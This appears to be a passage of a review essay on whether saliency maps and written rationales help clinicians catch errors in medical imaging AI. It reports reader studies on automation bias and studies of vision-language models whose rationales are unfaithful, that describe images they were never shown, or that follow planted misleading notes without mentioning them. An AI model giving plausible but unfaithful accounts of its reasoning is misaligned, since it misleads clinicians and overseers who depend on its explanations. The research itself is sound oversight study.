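Confidence already reflects the gap, so a stability check can add information only through the size of $\Delta$. Among ordinary images with similar gaps, the size of $\Delta$ predicted errors with an AUROC of just 0.515. Stability checks did help when something had corrupted the confidence itself. They distinguished images altered by an attacker from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Saliency maps might likewise be most useful where confidence is misleading, but in Chapagai and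 colleagues' study, moving to a new hospital was not enough to make them useful.

Confidence also has limits as a criterion for deferral, with an AUROC for false flags below 0.7 at all three sites. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) reports that the confidence models output in words or numbers fails as a criterion for deferring brain MRI cases, and cites audits in which models averaged 0.82 to 0.97 confidence on wrong answers. Deferral also moves the risk of error to the person who receives the case. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians who had no model.

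## What clinicians do when they are shown explanations

Chapagai and colleagues reduced each saliency map to a single number, which did little to distinguish correct flags from incorrect ones. A clinician looking at the same map might do better by recognizing a blood vessel or an old fracture and weighing it against the patient's history. Reader studies can test this, but few were designed to measure whether clinicians catch an AI system's errors, so their evidence about oversight is limited.

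### What a test of oversight needs

An overseer has to accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. A study that tests this must include cases where the AI is wrong, because otherwise a reader who accepts every answer without looking gets a perfect score.

A study must also report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and readers accept 85% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They get 68 + 8 = 76 cases right. With an explanation, they accept 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so they get 76 + 4 = 80 cases right. Their overall accuracy has improved, but they now catch four of the AI's 20 errors instead of eight.

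Comparing explained advice with no advice measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation, so one group of readers needs to get the advice without the explanation. Readings without any advice are also useful, because readers make some of the AI's mistakes on their own. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast imaging simulation with residents, tried to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence. It counted every answer that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, but some residents might have given the same wrong answer without the AI.

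In a study of insulin dosing, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers randomly shuffled the contents of the explanations in ten cases without telling the clinicians who received them. Imaging researchers could use the same control. If clinicians follow advice just as readily with a shuffled explanation as with a real one, they are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

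### Wrong advice without an explanation

The usual baseline for automation bias in radiology is a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

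| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists got between two and three right on average, and the very experienced ones got between five and six. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

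These gaps show how much the advice influenced the radiologists, but they overstate the harm from wrong advice. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have done alone. If the inexperienced group would have rated 55% of the mammograms correctly without help, right suggestions raised that figure by about 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 35. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures do not carry over directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

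A 2026 experiment with a commercial product did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with the product's prompts. The prompts outline suspicious areas and give each a score from 0 to 100. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. In these cases the AI gave no wrong location that readers could doubt, and they apparently took the lack of a prompt as a sign that the breast was healthy.

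Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cancer cases slightly less often, with 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 unaided. This small change probably explains only part of the drop in sensitivity. False prompts did less damage, and specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something. In one published example, the false prompts had scores of 35% or lower, so a low score may have reassured readers about an area that would otherwise have led them to recall the patient.

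Experience sometimes protects against false findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged brain scans on which an AI had marked normal vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times, though there were only 30 readings per group. An expert can check a marked vessel directly, which may be easier than checking a BI-RADS category shown alone.

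An older study of computer-aided mammography found the reverse. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), computer prompts raised sensitivity by 0.016 among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy breasts and lowered it by 0.145 among the six who were best. Averaging over all readers would have hidden most of that harm.

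### A biased model whose heatmaps showed the bias

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether saliency maps protect clinicians from a faulty model, a randomized experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest radiographs, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

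Each clinician first judged two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. Researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted features well outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

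Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little. But even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have done about four points worse with the biased model and its maps than with no AI.

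Of the four cases in the first section's table, this is the one in which a map exposes a fault. The map showed that the model was using the wrong evidence, and many clinicians followed the model anyway. A more faithful saliency method would not have fixed that. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates. A clinician who sees a patch of colour over the collarbones has to work out that the model is estimating age, while also diagnosing a patient. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers considered limited knowledge of AI a possible obstacle. The non-clinicians who judged Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed classifier were similarly undecided about a model whose maps showed a planted cue.

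The clinicians saw only three patients with biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. Someone who used the same model every day might eventually notice that it highlighted bones in all the elderly patients. The participants were also not radiologists, and radiologists might find those heatmaps stranger.

### Boxes and example images

A team led from Johns Hopkins University ran a randomized experiment with radiologists in 2022 and published it in 2024. It compared two kinds of explanation for advice on chest radiographs. A local explanation was a box around the area that had supposedly informed the AI. A global explanation was a typical image of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the radiograph being read. Three radiologists made both kinds by hand to imitate a high-performing system, so the boxes were probably better placed than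 most real saliency maps.

The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians, most of them still in training. Each looked at eight radiographs, saw the advice and could then accept, modify or reject it. Six of the eight suggestions were correct.

| | Box (local) | Example image (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
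| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Correct diagnoses overall | 75.7% | 70.7% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and the team notes that there may have been too few such cases to detect an effect. About three quarters of the final diagnoses in these cases were wrong in both groups.

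The overall figures are a poor result for oversight. The advice was right about 75% of the time, so a physician who accepted all of it without opening a radiograph would have scored about 75%. Physicians shown boxes did no better, and those shown example images did slightly worse. Physicians also spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice, so wrong advice does not seem to have made them stop and check.

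The team also calculated a measure it calls "simple trust", which is high when a physician quickly settles on the AI's diagnosis. Boxes raised it whether the advice was right or wrong. The team describes this as reliance without verification. That may be too harsh when the advice is right, since a radiologist who recognizes an obvious pneumothorax will also agree quickly, but quick agreement with wrong advice is hard to defend.

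When the advice was right, physicians who were not radiologists benefited from boxes only when the AI's displayed confidence was 80% or more, while radiologists benefited only when it was lower. However, the team had drawn tighter boxes for the more confident advice, so these differences could be due to the confidence figure, the tightness of the boxes, or both.

Results varied a great deal between cases. The AI sometimes diagnosed pneumonia on a normal radiograph. Of the physicians who saw a box around the supposed pneumonia, 21% correctly called the image normal, compared with 39% of those who saw an example image. When the AI mistook a rib fracture for a lung nodule, 22% of physicians who saw a box were correct, compared with 6.5% of those who saw an example image. Each percentage is based on about 30 people.

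In this experiment, boxes worked better than example images when the AI was right. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either type of explanation was better than none.

### Studies that found a benefit

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians diagnostic advice on chest radiographs, with or without an annotation showing where the abnormality was. They labelled the advice as coming from an AI or a radiologist. Annotations improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66%. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not statistically significant, though annotations seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case. With annotations, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

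The result shows that a good annotation helps physicians see what a correct diagnosis refers to. But all the advice was correct, so a physician who trusted every annotation blindly would have gained the most. In the study's statistical model, annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 when the advice was labelled as a radiologist's, but by only 1.31 (2.30 times the interaction term of 0.57) when it was labelled as an AI's. The difference between the two labels could be chance, but 2.30 should not be quoted as the effect of explaining an AI's advice.

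*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit outside radiology, but it also tested only correct advice. In the lung CT study that found a gain from Grad-CAM maps, radiologists always saw the map on their second reading of a scan, so the gain may have come from rereading the scan rather than from the map.

Saliency maps have usually added little when clinicians had already seen the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and because the maps came last, it may reflect another look at the scan. The review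 rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

### Rejecting a correct diagnosis

A strange-looking map can also lead a clinician to reject good advice. The clearest example comes from *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), in which eight radiologists assessed 300 cases alone and then, more than two weeks later, with an AI system's predictions and class activation maps. In one case, the AI correctly identified a cancer, but seven of the eight radiologists thought its map highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of a benign lesion.

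Advocates of saliency maps recommend that overseers distrust a diagnosis when the map looks wrong. Following that advice here would have left a cancer undiagnosed. If the map was unfaithful, this is the false alarm in the first section's table. Otherwise, the model reached the right answer from evidence that radiologists didn't recognize.

However, the map may not have caused the rejection. All eight radiologists had called the lesion benign before they saw the map, and some might have kept that view without it. Zhong and colleagues describe seven other disputed cases, in which the radiologists' opinions of the maps were a poor guide to what they did.

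| AI's diagnosis | Radiologists who thought the map highlighted the wrong region | What the radiologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, correct | 7 of 8 | Seven stayed with benign; one switched to malignant |
| Malignant, correct | 8 of 8 | All four junior radiologists switched from benign to malignant |
| Malignant, correct | 8 of 8 | Four switched from benign to malignant |
| Benign, correct (two cases) | 8 of 8 in each | Three senior radiologists switched from malignant to benign in each |
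| Malignant, wrong | 6 of 8 | Six stayed with benign; two switched to malignant |
| Benign, wrong | 0 of 8 | Six stayed with malignant; one switched to malignant |
| Benign, correct | 0 of 8 | Five stayed with malignant |

In four of these cases, every radiologist thought the map was wrong, yet several followed the AI and were right to do so. In the last case, every radiologist approved of the map, but five still rejected a correct diagnosis. Zhong and colleagues' own examples therefore contradict their claim that radiologists changed their assessments only when they considered the map clinically relevant. The cases were selected, so they do not show how often each pattern occurred.

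Across all 300 cases, assistance raised the radiologists' average sensitivity from 67.9% to 74.0%, while their specificity barely changed (from 83.0% to 83.6%). The AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 70.8%. The radiologists therefore did not follow many of the AI's correct cancer diagnoses, but they also avoided many of its false alarms. Because nobody saw the predictions without the maps, we cannot tell from this study how the maps affected either result.

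The radiologists worked from stored images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 set of guidelines for sonographers, notes that no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan.

### Who decides when the AI is wrong

All these results depend on an answer key. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) measured how much. They had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee radiographs, once alone and once with an imperfect AI that displayed its prediction, a confidence score and a Grad-CAM map. When working with the AI, the students recorded their own answer before seeing its prediction.

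The AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when answers were scored against the dataset's public labels. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then graded the same 50 images and judged 23 too uncertain to label. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 images for which the panel could not determine the correct answer.

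The students' first answers, recorded before they saw the AI's output, also help separate its influence from coincidence. Under the public labels, seeing the output changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones. Students agreed with wrong advice in 15.6% of all answers, or about 400, but in most of these they had already made the same mistake. The experiment provides little evidence about explanations themselves, because the students were not clinicians and everyone who got the AI's advice also got the map. It suggests that reader studies on borderline diseases should use more than one reference standard.

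### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Researchers often use "trust", "reliance" and "accuracy" as if they meant the same thing. Trust is an attitude, and studies measure it by asking people. Reliance is behaviour, such as adopting the AI's diagnosis. Accuracy is whether the final diagnosis is right. An overseer needs a fourth quality, appropriate reliance, which means following right advice more often than wrong advice.

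Explanations sometimes change people's attitudes. The non-radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment rated annotated advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, but their confidence in their own diagnoses hardly changed. A survey of 97 clinicians in the *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* review found high trust in Grad-CAM maps, but it did not measure what clinicians did with them. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians rated the two kinds of explanation as about equally useful, although they decided faster and agreed with the AI more readily when it showed boxes. Clinicians' own reports are therefore not a reliable way to tell whether an explanation influences them.

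There is also good evidence that explanations can increase clinicians' reliance on AI and, when its advice is right, their accuracy. There is much weaker evidence that explanations help clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, compared with example images, boxes raised physicians' accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by an estimated 2.5 when it was wrong. Boxes may have made physicians slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but the estimate for wrong advice is too imprecise to say. With Jabbour and colleagues' biased model, the estimated benefit of explanations was small and might have been zero. None of these experiments shows that a saliency map makes clinicians better at catching an AI's errors.

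### The "false hope" argument

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam predicted much of this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argued that current explanation methods cannot justify an AI's decision about an individual patient.

Their main reason is that clinicians conclude more from a heatmap than it shows. A heatmap of a chest radiograph may highlight a patch that contains a hazy opacity, part of the heart's border and some ordinary lung. It doesn't show which of these mattered, or whether the model interpreted it as a doctor would. Clinicians usually assume that the model used the feature they would have used. The explanation method is also an approximation with its own errors, so a clinician who was unsure about the model now has to judge both the model and the explanation.

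Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models thoroughly on varied groups of patients, and they caution against making explanations a condition of clinical use. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. The argument is compatible with developers and auditors using explanations to look for patterns across many cases.

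Testing cannot replace judgement about individual patients, because a model that does well on average may still be wrong about a particular patient. DeGrave and colleagues, who wanted explanations to be required, also warned that external tests can miss shortcuts. Validation alone is therefore not enough, but it doesn't follow that saliency maps provide what is missing. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the model's own confidence was a better guide to its errors than the saliency maps were.

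Others accept the criticism of heatmaps but propose better explanations. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models designed to be understandable, instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. MedicalPatchNet, whose map is exact by design, is a partial example. This design removes the explanation method's own errors, but a patch still contains several things, and the map doesn't show which of them the model used. Clinicians also might not act on even a perfect explanation, as their response to the biased model's heatmaps suggests.

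A more modest defence is that explanations help clinicians use correct advice. If an AI is right in 95% of cases, helping clinicians see what it has found could benefit far more patients than it harms. Results from Gaube and colleagues, including Ghassemi, support this. This is a reason to use saliency maps to point out disease, but not to rely on clinicians who have them to catch the AI's errors in the other 5% of cases.

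### What radiologists say they want

Radiologists mostly want explanations. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents from hospitals in one metropolitan area. Forty-two of the 46 said they could not trust a model without explainability. Among residents, 65% wanted heatmaps, as did 79% of radiologists with more than ten years of experience. Of the senior radiologists, 86% wanted the model to express its findings in standard scoring systems such as BI-RADS, an option that no resident selected.

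If a model disagreed with them, only three of the 46 would dismiss its diagnosis outright. Most would look for more information, and 26 would examine the model's explanation. A misleading map could then do real damage, because the radiologist would be using it to decide whether the model's diagnosis or their own was right.

The senior radiologists seem aware of this problem. Among them, 86% worried about biased data or training, compared with 45% of the residents. But only half of the seniors thought an explainable model would be better at revealing such bias, and the other half were unsure. Most respondents also said they might use a model that consistently matched radiologists even if it offered no explanation. This is hard to reconcile with the 42 respondents who called explainability necessary for trust, unless people are willing to use tools they do not fully trust. Respondents said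 they would judge a model's output first by its performance, then by its confidence and then by the quality of its explanations, which is close to the order Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

### What the rules expect of overseers

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, warns that automation bias can weaken image readers' ability to oversee AI tools. It also describes the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm.

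Thomas Dratsch suggested several safeguards to the RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. The studies of model confidence give some support to the first. The mammography experiment did not test any of them.

According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption behind that request and found little support for it, at least for heatmaps.

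The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic imaging software. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. The design must also let overseers remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

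The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its general requirement for staff to have adequate knowledge of AI took effect on 2 February 2025. The oversight rules in Article 14 were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the rules do not yet bind the makers of diagnostic software in December 2026.

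Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites chest radiography research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. The Act does not specifically require developers to show in a reader study that overseers catch the system's errors. A developer could therefore supply heatmaps, warnings and an override button without measuring how often clinicians use them to correct a wrong diagnosis.

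## Medical models that explain images in words

Many newer medical systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and return an answer in words, often with a written rationale and sometimes with a box around the finding. This partly answers Ghassemi and colleagues' objection to heatmaps, since a sentence can name a feature as well as a place. For example, a clinician could read that a model is estimating the patient's age instead of having to work that out from a heatmap over the collarbones. But a rationale is still a local explanation, and it can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

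### How a model produces a rationale or a box

With the classifiers in most saliency studies, a separate method computes the map after the model has produced its scores. A vision-language model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer. An image encoder turns the radiograph into a series of vectors, and a language model takes these together with the question and writes one fragment of a word at a time. Each fragment can depend on the image, the question and everything written so far. For an image $x$, a question $q$, a rationale $r$ and an answer $a$, with the rationale written first,

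$$p(r, a \mid x, q) = p(r \mid x, q)\; p(a \mid x, q, r)$$

This formula does not require $r$ to explain $a$. The rationale may depend little on the image and instead describe what such images usually show. The answer may also depend little on the rationale, because the model can still use the image and the wording of the question directly. If the model writes the answer first, the rationale cannot have influenced it.

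Models often write a box as text, giving the coordinates of its corners. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) compares systems that write boxes along with the report, such as MAIRA-2, with systems that had to locate each sentence in the image afterwards, such as CheXagent-2. Boxes added afterwards cannot have influenced the report.

When a model writes a box before a sentence, the box could influence the sentence, but the training data may not teach the model to use it that way. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) includes the instructions for preparing such data. A language model receives finished reasoning and inserts a box before each relevant sentence without changing the wording. A model trained on these examples learns to write the box first, which makes the box appear to have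 guided the sentence, even though the sentences in the examples were written before the boxes were added.

### Taking the image away

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked frontier models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from medical images that it had not been given, its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

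The team also trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a model used the image.

Across six benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without images. This figure understates the importance of images because it includes answers that were right by chance. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without them, so it kept two thirds of its accuracy. But each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20%, and the model kept only about half of its advantage over that. A model that can guess an answer without the image may still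 use the image when it has one.

Removing the image sometimes harms a model's written reasoning more than its answers. *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced its images with blank ones and scored five models' reasoning against a checklist for each case. Accuracy fell by roughly 25%, while the reasoning scores fell by 30 to 51%. A checklist can expose invented details that would otherwise seem plausible.

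The effect of removing an image varies with the model and the set-up. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images with blank placeholders in 60 Italian exam questions that required them. Accuracy fell by 27.9% for GPT-4o but by only 2.4 to 8.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) instead showed nine newer models a plain grey image. None reported a finding, and all nine asked for a better image, which their instructions allowed.

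*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) calls a model visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is removed or made uninformative. But the new prediction may only show the model's default answer. In Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues' *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three models were given noise or a photograph of a cat, and every answer they gave to a question about a finding was "No". Their accuracy on these images therefore depended on how often "No" was correct, and did not show how they used real radiographs.

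### Swapping the radiograph

In their main test, Lotfinia and colleagues asked eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about radiographs, then replaced each radiograph with another patient's. The new image had either the same label for the finding in question or the opposite one. Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the label was opposite and 22.3% when it was the same, so it used the image to some extent. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "Yes" to every question.

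Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, higher than the multimodal systems that used the image.

The team also blacked out the box that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Two other radiologists read a sample of the same altered images. Blacking out the box changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's, compared with 20.5% to 27.7% for the three multimodal models that used the image. One of these two radiologists judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes covered the finding's main location, so an unchanged answer may mean that enough evidence remained outside the box.

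### Erasing the lesion

Gurram and colleagues erased the lesion itself and filled the gap with realistic tissue. Each case also had a control image, in which they used the same tool to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. Their main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap:

$$\mathrm{ESG} = \Pr(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - \Pr(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

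A model "denies" a finding if it answers that the finding is absent or gives no definite answer. If it denies 60% of erased lesions and 12% of intact ones, its ESG is 0.48. A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer or responds only to signs of editing.

The nine models were GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They answered correctly on 83 to 89% of images with a lesion. After the team erased the lesion from 219 images, the models still reported it in 41.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 61.6% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of them. The ESG ranged from 0.269 to 0.470, so the answers depended only partly on the lesion.

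Some of these reports may have been right, because the erasures were imperfect. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. On the 20 images they accepted as free of the finding, the nine models reported it 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 56.1). In those cases, a rationale that described the lesion would describe something the specialists could not see. The sample is small, and more radiologists are still reading the images.

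These tests need only a model's inputs and outputs, so researchers can run them on commercial models, whereas Pedersen and colleagues' MedCLIP probes required access to internal features. These tests show what a model's answer depends on, but they do not directly test its written reasoning.

### Changing the reasoning

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (*Position, Not Provenance*, 2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took reasoning that LLaVA-Med and MedGemma had written about radiology images and changed one clinical detail, such as "left" to "right". They then inserted the edited text as if the model had just written it and let the model complete the answer. LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the edited text in 73.5% of eligible cases, and MedGemma in 61.6%. Changing the side had the least effect in both models.

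The reasoning therefore often influences the answer. When it doesn't, the model may not be using the reasoning at all, or it may have used the image to reject a false statement. The image probably explains some of these cases, since both models relied more on the text when the researchers replaced the image with a grey one.

A model's rationale can determine its answer without describing the image. LLaVA-Med followed its edited reasoning more often than MedGemma did, but in Lotfinia and colleagues' study, a LLaVA-Med model ignored the radiograph completely. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so their results may not reflect the same behaviour. Still, testing whether a model's answer follows its reasoning does not show whether that reasoning is based on the image.

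### Misleading notes and marks

Hospital systems often give a model more than the image, and some of that material may be wrong. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) added misleading referral notes, earlier reports, draft notes, another patient's radiograph or a misplaced arrow to 240 chest X-ray cases. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When a model had answered correctly from the image alone, misleading text changed its answer in 46 to 78% of cases on average, and misleading visual material did so in 36 to 62%, depending on the source.

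When misleading text changed a model's answer, the new answer matched the misleading suggestion 74.6% of the time. The rate was 17.6% for visual material, which suggests that images and arrows mostly disrupted the models' answers without steering them toward the suggestion. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 30.4% with the image alone to 10.8% with a misleading draft note. The models had to choose one of 12 labels and could not abstain. They also gave no rationales, so the study does not show whether they would have mentioned the note.

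According to Bhowal and colleagues, Moll and colleagues gave a chest X-ray model a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box, and found that text affected the model's explanations more than image cues did. They also found that the quality of an explanation was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

A model may follow a misleading cue even when its explanation mentions that cue. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed this with non-medical images in *Beyond What They Say*. They added marks endorsing a wrong answer to 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had previously judged correctly. The model then chose the wrong answer for 44 scenes and didn't mention the marks in 40 of those. Adding misleading text as well made its explanations more open but its answers worse. It was wrong on 49 scenes, and only six of its explanations for those mentioned neither cue, while 35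 mentioned the text but not the marks.

The text a system displays also affects what a clinician learns. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that models answering medical questions without images mentioned planted claims far more often in their reasoning than in the visible reply. A clinician who sees only the reply could easily miss that a false claim had entered the reasoning.

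### CheXthought as a human reference

To judge a model's rationale, researchers need a reference to compare it with. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected 103,592 accounts of how radiologists and trainees interpreted 50,312 chest radiographs. The 501 participants, from 71 countries, explained their reasoning aloud while tracing the relevant areas with a cursor. Software linked each cursor position to the words spoken at the time, so each account contains both the participant's reasoning and the cursor's path across the image.

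The cursor shows where people chose to point, which may differ from where they looked. Participants could also open the original radiology report after about two minutes, and the median account took 5.3 minutes, so parts of many accounts may reflect the report.

Each image also lacks a single human reference. Readers agreed almost perfectly on pneumothorax (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on pneumonia (0.30). The areas they traced overlapped with an average IoU of 0.60.

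Three other radiologists rated human and model accounts of 300 radiographs without knowing who or what had produced them. On a scale of 1 to 5, the human accounts averaged 4.81, GPT 5.2's 4.14, MedGemma 1.5's 4.13 and Claude Opus 4.5's 3.89. GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were weakest at stating where an abnormality was, with location scores of 3.42 and 2.96 on abnormal images. In one example, an account given the lowest mark placed an opacity in the wrong lung.

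These ratings measure how correct and plausible an explanation is, but they cannot show what led the model to its answer. A model might use valid evidence that no radiologist mentioned, or it might write a textbook rationale for an answer it inferred from the wording of the question.

### Training models to ground their statements

Sharma and colleagues also used the accounts to train one version of a base model on the reasoning alone and another version of the same model on both the reasoning and the traced positions. Comparing the two gives an estimate of what the positions added.

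| Measure | Reasoning only | Reasoning and positions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on two outside datasets | 52.3% | 62.7% |
| Radiologists' rating of stated locations (two datasets) | 4.00 and 3.84 | 4.33 and 4.26 |
| Findings still reported after their region was blacked out | 6% | 4% |
| Correlation between Grad-CAM maps and human attention | 0.083 | −0.004 |

The positions clearly improved accuracy and the stated locations, but not clearly faithfulness, since the difference between 6% and 4% could easily be chance. Both figures were much lower than the 47.4% for MedGemma 1.5, which is encouraging, but the test did not mask a different part of the image as a control. Without an image, both versions still reported findings every time. The Grad-CAM result is hard to interpret, because a model can use the right evidence without searching the image as a person does, and Grad-CAM may be wrong.

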